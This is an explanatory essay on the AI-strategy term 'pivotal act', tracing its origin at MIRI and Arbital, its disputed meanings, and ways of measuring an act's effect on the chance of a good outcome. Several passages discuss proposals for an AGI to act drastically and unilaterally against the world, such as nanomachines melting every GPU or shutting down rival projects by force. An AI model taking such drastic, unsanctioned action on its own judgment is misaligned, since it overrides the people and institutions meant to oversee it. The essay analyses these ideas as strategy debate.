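# What counts as a pivotal act in AI strategy: effect, timing and unity

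## Where the term came from and what is in dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" around 2015. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to make sure smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. In discussions of the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that ends, or drastically cuts, the danger that someone builds an AI which destroys humanity's future. Most people who use the term would accept this definition, but they disagree about whether an action must meet other conditions. Some look only at the effect, while others have in mind one group using one very powerful AI to do something drastic and sudden to everybody else.

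### The worry behind the term

The argument that produced the term uses three other technical terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, or more. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the field as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and extinction is the clearest example.

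Suppose one developer builds AGI, aligns it carefully, and uses it for nothing dangerous. That developer has done no harm, but it has not stopped another from buying the same chips, reading the same research, and switching on a badly aligned system a year later. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the powerful actors hold back together, he argued, they only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress halt worldwide. He added that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

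Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, and they are probably best read as illustrations. The race itself is easier to document. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre described a handful of very large companies competing to build full AGI with little regulation or outside oversight. A critic can accept that several companies will have AGI and still doubt that one of them will destroy the world, since governments and large firms may hold the stronger systems and be able to contain a rogue one after somebody builds it. The idea of a pivotal act matters most to people who do not expect such containment to work.

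The acute risk period is the stretch of time in which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe with new technology and nothing reliably stops it. MIRI (2017), in a fundraising and strategy update, arrived at the idea by reasoning backwards from a good outcome. In its view, people should work out slowly what the best long-run future looks like, because anyone who rushes will probably lock in mistakes. For that they need a stable period, which cannot start until the acute risk period has ended. MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get the technology in time was an AGI that automates a small set of science and engineering tasks, with no more capability than those tasks require.

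The phrase "pivotal act" does not appear in that update, but people mostly use it to mean whatever ends the acute risk period. In MIRI's chain, the goal is to end the danger. MIRI forecast that somebody would use AGI to get there, but added in a footnote that it saw other, less probable paths that still deserved some effort.

### From "pivotal event" to "pivotal act"

Yudkowsky wrote up the concept on Arbital, a website its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) dates the page to 2015. An archived copy of Arbital's *By Likes* index lists the page under its original title, "Pivotal event". The one-line summary there is the question of which types of AI, if they work, can do things that "drastically change the nature of the further game".

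The earlier definition was broader than the current one. An event counted as pivotal if it settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the conditions that would later decide between them. These writers use "win" to mean a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe and secures most of the possible value. An unaligned AI taking over the universe was therefore a pivotal event, and so was an act that prevented all hostile superintelligences (hostile AIs far beyond human ability). Grouping the two made some sense, because a system strong enough to save the world is probably strong enough to wreck it too, and a single word for both is useful when asking which AI systems can change everything.

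On 16 November 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, after checking with Yudkowsky, edited the page so that "pivotal act" covered only good events, because the wide sense caused trouble in conversation. People who used the term were usually asking about ways to end the acute risk period. The answer to how hard pivotal acts tend to be changes wildly if destroying the world counts as one, since destroying it looks drastically easier than saving it. Bensinger rarely needed a word for good and bad events together, and he knew of no short, unambiguous phrase for the good ones. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement", but few people adopted it, and it left "pivotal" applying to both kinds. Since the edit, the page has called the bad events "existential catastrophes" and the whole class "astronomically significant events".

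The old text gave an event three ways to qualify. The new summary sentence keeps two, settling a win or drastically raising its probability, and drops the third, changing the conditions of the contest. A worked example further down Arbital's *Pivotal act* still relies on the third. In that example, an AI with restricted abilities helps its operators to upload fifty researchers, that is, to copy their minds into computers, and the copies run at ten thousand times human speed so that they have time to solve alignment. The researchers may fail, but the upload still counts as a pivotal act on the page because it changes what winning depends on. This leaves the definition slightly inconsistent with its best example, though the missing clause may do no damage, since one can argue that the upload also qualifies by greatly raising the probability of a win.

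### How the phrase spread

For years, few people read this writing. Arbital closed in 2017, and LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* says that most of Arbital's alignment writing never found the readership it deserved. Raemon did not hear people discuss pivotal acts until 2020.

The change was that MIRI started arguing in public. Its executive, Nate Soares, had written in December 2020 that the research push of 2017 had largely failed. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) lists talking with others in the field and writing up its own background views among its main work of 2021 and 2022. The best-known product was the MIRI conversations, a series of lightly edited chat logs. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index dates the first to 15 November 2021, one day before Bensinger's edit. The last, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), came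 out the following March.

Most readers probably met the term in that first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). In a chat with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described his best-case scenario, in which only a very few actors have AGI for three months to two years. During that time, somebody must do something that stops the world from ending once too many others have it. He said the act has to "flip the gameboard". He argued that it would take an AGI, because if people could do it unaided they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. His example was self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He immediately added that he did not plan to do this and that it was not the easiest act to align. He used it to show how powerful an act would need to be and how far outside acceptable politics it would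 lie.

The definition of a pivotal act mentions neither AGI nor GPUs. Yudkowsky concluded by argument that the act would involve an AGI, and he chose the GPU example partly so that he could disown it. Still, readers who learn the term from this passage will picture a small group using an AGI to strike a single devastating blow. He reinforced that picture the next year in *AGI Ruin*, describing a pivotal act as the task that an aligned AGI must perform to prevent other people from building a lethal one, and calling it "some single very large thing". That is narrower than the Arbital page, whose first listed example of a potential pivotal act is a powerful enhancement of human intelligence, with no mention of AI.

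Critics also assumed the narrow picture. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch treated a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act". His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argued against plans to use AGI to shut down all rival projects by force.

In a post of 7 June 2022, Raemon complained about all this. He thought most people had learned the term from context and had never read the article, and he objected in particular to stretching it to cover anything that delays AGI for some years or decades. There is decent evidence for the first complaint. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, gives an open guess at the meaning, with a question mark after "single entity", and leaves open whether destroying the world would count. All its examples come from the first MIRI conversation. More than a year after Raemon's post, Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not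 be What You Think they are*, found that many people still equated the term with using AGI to take over the world.

Some people who replied to Raemon blamed the name. One argued that a term whose meaning needs guarding should start with a duller, more exact name, such as "gigayear benefit". Frequent use might shorten that to "gigyben", which would mean almost nothing to outsiders, and the commenter thought such an odd word would be less likely to drift in meaning. The commenter was not proposing to rename pivotal acts now. Another wanted people to stop using the term altogether because it divides possible actions artificially and encourages heroics. The reply was that anyone who dislikes the concept should avoid the word rather than dilute its meaning. That seems fair as etiquette, but it assumes that the term has an agreed meaning, and the written definition settles less than its defenders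 tend to suppose.

### The current wording

In February 2025 LessWrong took over the public contents of Arbital, and its copy of the page is now the standard one. The opening sentence calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will predictably want to stretch and should not, and defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the page, researchers since late 2021 have used the term for good events that upset the gameboard, those that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win".

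The two definitions can disagree. The opening sentence is about the difference an action actually makes in the end, while the report of usage is about probability. If somebody turned a slim chance of a win into a good one, and humanity then lost anyway through bad luck, the act would count as pivotal under the probability wording but not under the other. The wording also shifts from "actions", which somebody performs, to "events", which may be the work of thousands of people who never met, or of nobody.

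Neither wording refers to suddenness, a single agent, AI or force. The gameboard metaphor is weak evidence that the act must be sudden, although people usually upset a gameboard all at once.

AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?* says that the term typically refers to an act that uses powerful AI for unilateral action against existential risk, usually by delaying AI or limiting who can build it. It adds that Yudkowsky originally meant something more specific. That is only partly right, because each sense includes acts that the other excludes. A company that used its AI to wreck its rivals' hardware and gained four years would fit the common usage, but would probably fail Arbital's test if nobody had a way to turn those years into lasting safety. Human intelligence enhancement that spread through ordinary clinics in many countries would fit Arbital's list but not the common usage. Two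 people can therefore both use the term correctly, each in a different sense, and misunderstand each other.

### The open questions

A hypothetical case helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose that every country with advanced chip factories joins an agreement on AI. Over ten years, the members build up inspections until nobody can train a dangerous system unnoticed. No one has solved alignment by then. Does this count as a pivotal act?

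Whether the agreement counts as a pivotal act depends partly on how large an effect the term requires. The inspections surely improve humanity's chances, but "large" and "drastically" are imprecise, and the agreement might collapse in its twentieth year. The answer also depends on which effect counts. The members have stopped dangerous AI for now, but they haven't secured the good future that the stop was meant to allow. People who care about the term disagree over whether stopping dangerous AI is enough, and whether only delaying it ever could be.

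Ten years of negotiation and slow construction also contain no obvious moment when the gameboard flipped. The work belongs to dozens of governments and many inspectors, and on Critch's reading of the term that alone would rule it out. The means also differ from those in the GPU example, since the members used no AGI and, so far, no force. Under Arbital's wording, only the size and kind of the effect matter, but someone who learned the term from the nanomachine example would probably say no before considering either.

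## How large an effect an act must have

Under Arbital's wording, the ten-year inspection agreement would count as a pivotal act if it raised the chance of a win by enough. This condition is the effect criterion. To apply it, someone has to name the act, settle the baseline (what would have happened without the act), estimate the chance of a win in both cases, and compare the two estimates. The plainest comparison is a subtraction:

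P(win | act) − P(win | no act)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of a win if the countries go on racing and a 45% chance if they set up the inspections. The agreement then raises the chance of a win by 25 percentage points.

The second estimate depends on what counts as the act, which is harder to decide than it looks. If the act is the signing, the estimate has to allow for members who sign and then never set up inspections. If the act is the whole ten years of work, the estimate should be higher. Two people who agree on every fact about the agreement can therefore reach different estimates if one counts only the signing and the other includes the inspections.

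Choosing the wrong baseline probably causes worse mistakes. People tend to compare the outcome of an act with the world the day before, when they should compare it with what would have happened without the act. If the same governments were about to settle on a weaker deal that gave a 40% chance of a win, the stronger agreement adds only 5 percentage points. Yudkowsky reasons this way on Arbital, where he credits the upload of the fifty researchers with a large effect partly because there would be no uploads by default.

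The notation P(win | act) can also mislead. Read literally, it is the probability of a win given that the act has happened, and learning this can raise the probability for reasons other than the act's effects. For example, governments that sign a strict AI treaty probably take the danger seriously, and might have done something useful without the treaty. The effect criterion should credit the act only with what it causes. Statisticians sometimes make this explicit by writing P(win | do(act)).

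### Red aces and black aces

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to explain how large the effect must be. The aces are superintelligences, red for the good ones and black for the disastrous ones. Many more cards stand for AI systems that do things like play chess or trade shares. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up, or some card that stops the game. Yudkowsky was answering people who said that companies would build voice-operated assistants instead of general AI because consumers want assistants. Voice assistants are among the other cards, and dealing them doesn't remove the aces from the deck.

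Some cards change the deck. A card that shifted the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though it would not end the game. A card that made the dealing 1% faster or slower, or that added or removed a non-ace, would not be pivotal. Yudkowsky calls a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

If the dealer is bound to reach an ace eventually, the chance of a win equals the share of aces that are red. The pivotal card therefore raises the chance of a win by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%, while the merely desirable card raises it by 1 point, from 50% to 51%. The cards can also be compared by their effect on the odds, which are the chance of a win divided by the chance of no win. The odds ratio is the odds after the act divided by the odds before. The pivotal card moves the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an odds ratio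 of 81, and the merely desirable card has an odds ratio of about 1.04.

The two cards differ so much that either measure separates them, so the example doesn't show which measure to use. The choice matters for an act that raises the chance of a win from 0.01% to 1%. Such an act adds 0.99 percentage points, slightly less than the card that Yudkowsky refuses to call pivotal, but it multiplies the odds by 101, which is more than the card that he accepts.

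| Case | Chance before | Chance after | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital's pivotal card | 10% | 90% | 80 points | 81 |
| Arbital's desirable card | 50% | 51% | 1 point | 1.04 |
| Inspection agreement (invented) | 20% | 45% | 25 points | 3.3 |
| Act in a nearly hopeless world (invented) | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 points | 101 |
| Act in a nearly safe world (invented) | 95% | 99.9% | 4.9 points | 53 |

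So whether the act in the nearly hopeless world "drastically increases" the probability of a win depends on how one measures an increase. The inspection agreement, however, falls in the wide gap between the two cards on both measures, and Arbital sets no threshold for deciding which side it belongs on.

### Why the measure matters to pessimists

Many people who use the term, including Yudkowsky, think a win is very unlikely. For someone who puts the chance at 0.01%, an act that raised it to 1% might be the best idea anyone had ever had, but it would still fail a test based on subtraction. Only an act that came close to saving the world could pass. Subtraction also gives odd results when the chance of a win is already high. At 95%, no act can add more than 5 points, so with a threshold of 10 points, even an act that removed nearly all of the remaining danger would not count as pivotal.

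The odds ratio avoids both results, and people with different baselines can agree on it. Say an act multiplies the odds of a win by ten. Someone who started at 50% ends at about 91%, and someone who started at 1% ends at about 9%. If they measured the effect in percentage points, they would disagree about whether the act added 41 points or 8, even though they only disagree about how likely a win was before the act.

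This works only if the act multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and many acts wouldn't. Suppose humanity must get past two independent dangers to win, and an act raises its chance of getting past one of them from 50% to certainty. A pessimist who gives humanity a 2% chance of surviving the other danger would think the act raises the chance of a win from 1% to 2%, which roughly doubles the odds. An optimist who puts that chance of survival at 98% would think the act raises the chance of a win from 49% to 98%, which multiplies the odds by 51. They would agree about what the act does but compute very different ratios.

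Odds ratios can also mislead when an act is a gamble, unless one works out the overall chance of a win before converting it to odds. If a world has a 10% chance of a win, and an act is equally likely to raise this to 30% or cut it to 1%, the overall chance rises to 15.5%, so the act helps. But the odds ratio is about 3.9 if the gamble succeeds and 1/11 if it fails. The geometric mean of these two ratios is about 0.6, which wrongly suggests that the act does harm.

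For deciding what to do, the difference between the probabilities of a win with and without the act is a better guide than their ratio. People ultimately want a win, and each percentage point adds equally to the chance of one, so nobody has a good reason to prefer going from 0.01% to 1% over going from 50% to 51%. A hundredfold improvement on a one-in-a-billion chance is still close to worthless. It also seems doubtful that anyone can tell a 0.01% chance of a win from a 0.1% chance, and a ratio with such a number as its denominator is mostly guesswork.

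Yudkowsky's wording mostly suggests measuring an act's effect by subtraction, as a difference in percentage points. He says the uploaded researchers could make the difference between achieving about 0% of all possible value and about 100% of it, and he speaks of a "huge percentage difference" at the end of the chain of effects. He also describes the upload as a hinge, with the best strategy drastically different before and after, but neither number directly measures that change. An act could add 20 points without changing anyone's strategy, for instance by making a plan they were already following much more reliable.

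He defends leaving out a threshold. If people could put solid numbers on how much each project raises the chance of a good long-run future, he argues, they could compare projects by calculation and would not need to sort them into pivotal and non-pivotal. He thinks they probably can't. That is a fair reason not to write "30 points" into the definition, but it means that "pivotal" stands in for a calculation nobody can do, and that users who disagree about a case in the middle can appeal only to his examples.

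### What the examples include and leave out

The first potential pivotal act listed on Arbital is enhancing human intelligence enough that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones. The others are tasks for a limited AI, meaning one that does one bounded job and little else. It could upload humans and run them at something closer to an AI's speed. It could prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It could also design or deploy nanotechnology, if this gave its operators a direct route to one of the other acts.

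Yudkowsky lists several events as too small to count as pivotal, including curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) and making a billion dollars on the stock market. He also lists an extremely expensive treatment that raises intelligence by the equivalent of 5 IQ points but works unreliably on people who are already very smart. His last example is an economic misfortune in which robotic cars wipe out the value of professional drivers' skills while central banks and labour regulations make it hard for the drivers to find other work.

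A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case, and so is a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to at least the equivalent of an IQ of 120.

Three of these examples concern intelligence. The 5-point treatment is too small, the gene therapy that sets a floor of 120 is borderline, and the enhancement that carries the best people beyond today's best is potentially pivotal. By most ordinary standards the gene therapy would be the greatest of the three, since it would help billions of people. Yudkowsky presumably ranks it below the elite enhancement because he expects a win to depend on a very hard research problem that a few exceptional minds have to solve. Someone who thought the real obstacle was foolish politics might rank those two the other way round. The lists are therefore partly a forecast of how humanity could win,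 and a reader who rejects the forecast can still accept the definition and reorder the examples.

Bensinger's edit left the other two lists covering catastrophes as well. World government is listed as borderline "astronomically significant", a label that describes the size of its effect, not whether it would be good or bad. Yudkowsky gives no argument for either borderline verdict. An argument would have been useful for world government, since it is the example closest to the treaties that people now propose.

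### One input among many

Most judgments that an act is not pivotal use a shortcut that doesn't require numbers. Yudkowsky noticed that strained arguments for calling something pivotal often rely on what he calls a large pool, a general good with many other causes, such as economic growth or mathematical progress. An act that helps only by adding to such a pool is unlikely to change the chance of a win by much, because the other inputs would have been there anyway.

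Yudkowsky's main example is an AI confined so tightly that it can output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This makes the AI very safe, and it could greatly advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research. He still does not count it as pivotal, because alignment would be no nearer a solution and the world would still be in danger. He allows that a reader might think of a brilliant use for the device tomorrow, and says MIRI would then reclassify it as a high priority.

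The same temptation can arise when a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Applicants may want to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars and unemployed truckers, or one on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. If asked why the trucker paper is relevant, the applicant can answer that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Each link may be true, but growth and relations between countries depend on so many other things that the paper would do very little to prevent an arms race.

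Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch because it uses the enormous importance of preventing something like a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that converts everything within its reach into paperclips, to justify work that does little to reduce the danger. He thinks people do this for understandable reasons. Hard problems are frightening because nobody knows whether they will make any progress, whereas a competent researcher can be sure of finishing the paper on truckers. If "pivotal" covered such work, funding would go to research that universities would have done anyway. He argues that even if the hard problems are too hard, the trucker paper makes sense only if no better neglected work is available.

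People who design limited AI face the same pressure to loosen the definition. They can easily make an AI that is perfectly safe but can do nothing pivotal, and Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Making one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter is hard. A loose definition would make this problem look solved, because even Google Maps could count as pivotal on the grounds that it might help alignment researchers drive to work faster.

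The large-pool test is a good rule of thumb, but it can't replace the estimate it stands in for. The size of an input matters, not how many others there are. A donor who supplied nine tenths of the money for a decisive project would have made the difference even if many others contributed. Some pools also have a tipping point. If a treaty takes effect when the fortieth country ratifies it, the fortieth ratification can matter enormously even though it looks just like the other thirty-nine.

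Whether an act counts as pivotal can also depend on how someone describes it. Yudkowsky contrasts the theorem-prover, one input to mathematics among many, with the uploaded researchers, who would be the only uploads in existence. But an opponent could just as truthfully describe the uploads as one more contribution to alignment research, which has many other contributors. Yudkowsky's verdict that the uploads are pivotal still holds because of how much work they would do. Fifty people running ten thousand times faster than normal would do half a million researcher-years of work in a single year. At ordinary speed they would add little, even as the only uploads.

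### A listed event that happened

One item on the list of small events has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), the proof takes up 17 million lines of computer code, and two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

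The judgement has held up. Alpöge also proved a much broader version of the hypothesis. Many other results in mathematics depend on that version, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explained. The proof established those conditional results, but it had no immediate practical applications. It did not show anyone how to align a superintelligence or prevent any company from building an unaligned one. The theorem was extraordinarily hard to prove and was the most famous open problem in its field, but the effect criterion does not take difficulty or fame into account.

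Political alarm about AI already had many causes before the proof added one more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, two months earlier, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had recently warned that Congress had perhaps a year left to act. Common Dreams (2026), which noted the bill, also reported the reaction to the proof. Within days, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving", and several members of the US Congress demanded curbs on the leading laboratories. Even if this reaction led to a worldwide halt, the large-pool test would count against calling the proof pivotal, because it was one of many contributions to the alarm.

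The mathematics might still matter in some way nobody foresees. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who checked the proof on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (2026), that his colleagues have years of work ahead to understand how to apply it. Yudkowsky would presumably answer as he did about the theorem-prover, that he would reclassify it when somebody produced a direct route to a win.

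The case also shows why P(win | act) has to be read causally. Many people probably thought a win less likely after 20 November, because they learned that AI was more advanced than they had supposed. Read as an ordinary conditional probability, P(win | act) would therefore make the proof look harmful. But the AI was just as capable the day before Alpöge published, so the danger had not grown. Building an AI that can prove such theorems is a separate event from proving one, and it might be judged differently.

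The proof is an easy test of the criterion, though, because its direct effect on the chance of a win is near zero, so every measure and every plausible threshold gives the same answer. It can't show where the threshold lies between 1 and 80 points. No one has yet done anything on the list of potential pivotal acts, so we can't similarly check whether those would help as much as Yudkowsky expects.

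### Guarding the word

Yudkowsky also defended his concept by calling "pivotal act" a guarded term. A companion page on Arbital, *guarded definition*, explains how people may use such terms. Under its rule, stretching a guarded term is "an unusually strong discourtesy", and a new case counts only if it very clearly fits and the people who wanted the term guarded agree that it does.

The page illustrates the rule with a dispute about natural selection. Alice argues that people are part of nature, that shoppers select their groceries, and that a programme in evolutionary biology should therefore fund her study of supermarkets. Bob and his colleagues then coin a new phrase, "ecologically natural selection", for such things as birds breeding in the wild. It would be extremely rude for Alice to claim that this phrase covers supermarkets too. Bob's request is easy to grant because he has given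 up the common phrase and asks to keep only the one he invented. "Pivotal act" is a weaker case for the rule because it consists of two ordinary words that readers already think they understand.

Some readers found the rule presumptuous. One commenter on Raemon's 2022 post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* had never heard of a guarded term, and objected that nobody can make something rude by declaring it so, since rudeness depends on a much wider social agreement. The commenter was also irritated by Arbital's statements about how "AI alignment researchers" use the word, thinking they probably described half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. To them, this felt like an attempt to control the terms everyone else had to think in. The commenter stopped reading and decided to keep using "pivotal act" as other people did.

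Raemon thought this was an overreaction. People were using the term only because Yudkowsky had considered the idea important and kept talking about it, so it seemed strange to refuse to find out what he meant. Raemon also took some of the blame for having shown the page to a general audience. Yudkowsky had written it as background reading for a community he hoped to build, on a website that never quite left its trial stage. Another participant asked how a field could have precise technical terms if the surrounding politics always blurred their meaning, and suggested replacing the charge of discourtesy with a polite request. That would address most of the complaint about tone, but under the rule as written, whoever set up the guard would still decide new cases.

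Another commenter objected that guarding the term's meaning cannot work, because jargon always changes and means different things in different settings. Writers who need the technical sense, the commenter argued, should spell it out. Raemon had already conceded much of this in an earlier post, *Avoiding Jargon Confusion*, doubting that punishing people for misusing jargon could stop them, since some like to sound clever or exaggerate and others have a related idea but no word for it.

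Raemon's remedy was to give the last group a word for what they meant. The design writer Donald Norman had introduced "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible, but designers kept using it for the visible marks that show people where to act. Correcting them did not change their usage, so in the 2013 edition of his book Norman supplied a second term, "signifier", for those marks. Yudkowsky and Bensinger named some concepts related to "pivotal act", but only catastrophes and the class of good and bad events together. There was no short name for a useful delay of a few years or for using an AGI to shut down one's rivals, the two senses into which the term has drifted. A word for each would probably have protected the original meaning better than the charge of discourtesy did.

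A change in a term's meaning may not always be a loss. A commenter on the earlier post gave the example of "infohazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone else to cause it. Many people now use the word only for information that harms those who have it or leads them to harm others. The commenter thought this meaning was more useful, and that the first definition of a concept is unlikely to be the best one. But the transition causes trouble, because some people use the old sense and some the new. Another commenter pointed out that even a careful speaker then has to add "in the original sense" every time, because listeners cannot tell which one is meant.

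People who accept that drift is a problem mostly blame the choice of name. McGraw Hill's *frequently asked questions* on student essays recommends stipulating a meaning when the word is new or an abbreviation, and warns of problems when a writer narrows an existing word. By that standard, "gigayear benefit", the dull alternative from Raemon's thread, would have been a better start. Raemon agreed that whoever coins a term should make it sturdy, and that an oddly specific idea should have an odd-sounding name. Raemon thought people would still misuse such a name to sound smart, but would find it harder to deny doing so. Someone else proposed acronyms, since nobody was using "CIA" for anything before they heard of the agency. Raemon disagreed strongly, because there are soon too many acronyms to tell apart easily.

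In a related case, Critch says in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies* that he pushed for about five years to replace "long-term AI risk" and "long-term AI safety" with "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety", where "x" stands for "existential". For audiences who don't know the prefix, he suggests "large scale risk". His terms include the size of the stakes, which makes it a little harder to present a study of unemployed truckers as work on the same subject.

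"Pivotal act" has kept its name and its guarded definition, but the misuse that Raemon and Mayer complained of suggests that guarding the term has had little success. Even if everyone followed the definition, it would exclude only the trucking and theorem-proving examples, where the effect is tiny on any measure. It doesn't help with an act that adds 25 percentage points, or one that multiplies very poor odds a hundredfold. Anyone who calls such an act pivotal would do better to state the baseline and the probabilities with and without the act.

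## Whether stopping or delaying dangerous AI is enough

People who agree on the baseline and the probabilities may still have different effects in mind when they call an act pivotal. The ten-year inspection agreement might prevent one catastrophe by catching a developer who was about to release a lethal system. It might stop every dangerous project in the world, give alignment researchers time to finish their work, or secure a good long-run future. People have called all four effects pivotal, and an act can have one without the others.

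Arbital's phrase "large positive difference a billion years later" refers only to the long-run future. Preventing a catastrophe, stopping all projects or buying time can make that difference, but none of these guarantees it. A pivotal act is commonly described as one that prevents catastrophic AI, but this description is narrower than Arbital's because it covers only one way of making the difference. Human intelligence enhancement could also make it, without preventing anyone from building anything.

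### Preventing one catastrophe

Yudkowsky thinks that stopping one dangerous project achieves very little. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that if someone stopped FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory, an open-source group could still destroy the world a year later. Critch quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

Suppose five actors have dangerous AI, and each independently has a 30% chance of destroying the world. Humanity's chance of surviving all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Stopping one of them raises this to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, a gain of only 7 percentage points, even if that actor really was about to kill everyone. Stopping four raises the chance of survival to 70%, and stopping the fifth adds the last 30 points, provided that no sixth appears.

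The result depends on the danger being evenly spread among developers. If one reckless developer had an 80% chance of destroying the world and the other four had 1% each, stopping the reckless one would raise the chance of survival from 19% to 96%. The effect criterion does not exclude such an act. Yudkowsky excludes it because he forecasts that many actors will soon be able to build lethal systems. A reader who expects only one or two such actors could accept his definition and still call the act pivotal.

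Most catastrophes are also too small to matter on this scale. One of Arbital's examples is a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians. Humanity would recover from this, so preventing it would save many lives but probably change very little a billion years later.

### Stopping every project

In Yudkowsky's card game, a complete and permanent stop would be a Joker that prevents the dealer from ever reaching an ace. He calls such a card astronomically significant but "not necessarily good". Humanity would escape the black aces, which stand for disastrous superintelligences, but would never draw a red one either. Someone who thinks people could flourish for millions of years without superintelligence might call this a win, while someone who thinks most of the possible value depends on superintelligence would say humanity had survived but lost nearly everything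 else. Yudkowsky presumably had this in mind when he wrote that an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences should, in the nice case, do so only temporarily.

A stop also raises the question of how much power the people who impose it would have. In a LessWrong discussion of what might go wrong after someone solves alignment, one commenter noticed that people use "pivotal act" both for gaining permanent control of the world and for preventing any other AGI from gaining control for the foreseeable future. The commenter thought prevention might be much easier. Many objections to pivotal acts are objections to permanent control. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* takes up one of them, whether a small part of humanity should have so much say over the future. It favors a competent worldwide collaboration, but argues that without one, whoever is at ground zero has to prevent the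 catastrophe. As the title suggests, such a group could do this and leave the shape of the future to everyone else.

In practice, it may be hard to stop dangerous AI for long without governing the world. In 2022 a reader of Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what an AGI team would do after destroying the world's AI chips. The reader expected governments to treat the team as an enemy, rebuild the factories and go on racing in a more hostile world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that destroying the existing chips would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The reader said that this was the problem, because any lasting act would seem to require the team to become a world government. Wentworth did not think the team would need military power, since a pivotal act need not anger governments. He offered some alternatives, but only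 to show the range of possibilities.

Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2021, when someone on LessWrong asked about destroying every chip factory on Earth. He said it would be a big event but not a pivotal one. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would allow the old chips to run AGI. The world would be different, but not obviously better. In the same discussion, destroying the large chip clusters and preventing anyone from assembling new ones did count as pivotal, because it would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to resume it.

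Someone replied that whether a ten-year delay is pivotal depends on how soon disaster is expected. A person who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years would certainly call ten extra years pivotal, since researchers would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. This is a fair point, because Yudkowsky was considering the world after the factories reopen, and if researchers solved alignment before then, the reopening would hardly matter.

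### What a delay needs

The card game also supports Raemon's objection to calling delay alone pivotal. If the dealer slows down, aces come out later but in the same proportion. Slowing the deal helps only if someone uses the extra time to change the cards.

One commenter replied to Raemon that a delay can be pivotal when it comes with a way to turn the time into a good long-run outcome. If some other plan will produce a win as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough. The alternative is an act that can hold for as long as the work takes. The commenter had noticed that Yudkowsky's own examples were mostly of this open-ended kind, and preferred them because predictions that people will manage something very novel within a set number of years often turn out wrong. Raemon agreed that a delay needs a plan. When Raemon had pointed this out in person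 to people who were using the term loosely, it seemed to be new to them.

Another participant already had such a pair in mind, which was to delay AGI by ten years and use that time to solve alignment. They expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve in about six months. That was their estimate of OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world in 2022.

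A simple model shows how much the length of the delay matters. Let T be the number of years researchers need to solve alignment, and suppose T follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. Researchers then have the same chance of succeeding in any given year, however long they have already been trying. The probability that a delay of d years is long enough is

P(T ≤ d) = 1 − e^(−d/20)

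A 3-year delay would be enough with probability 14%, the 10-year delay in the participant's plan with probability 39%, a 20-year delay with probability 63% and a 60-year delay with probability 95%. Even the 20-year delay, which equals the average time needed, would fail more than a third of the time.

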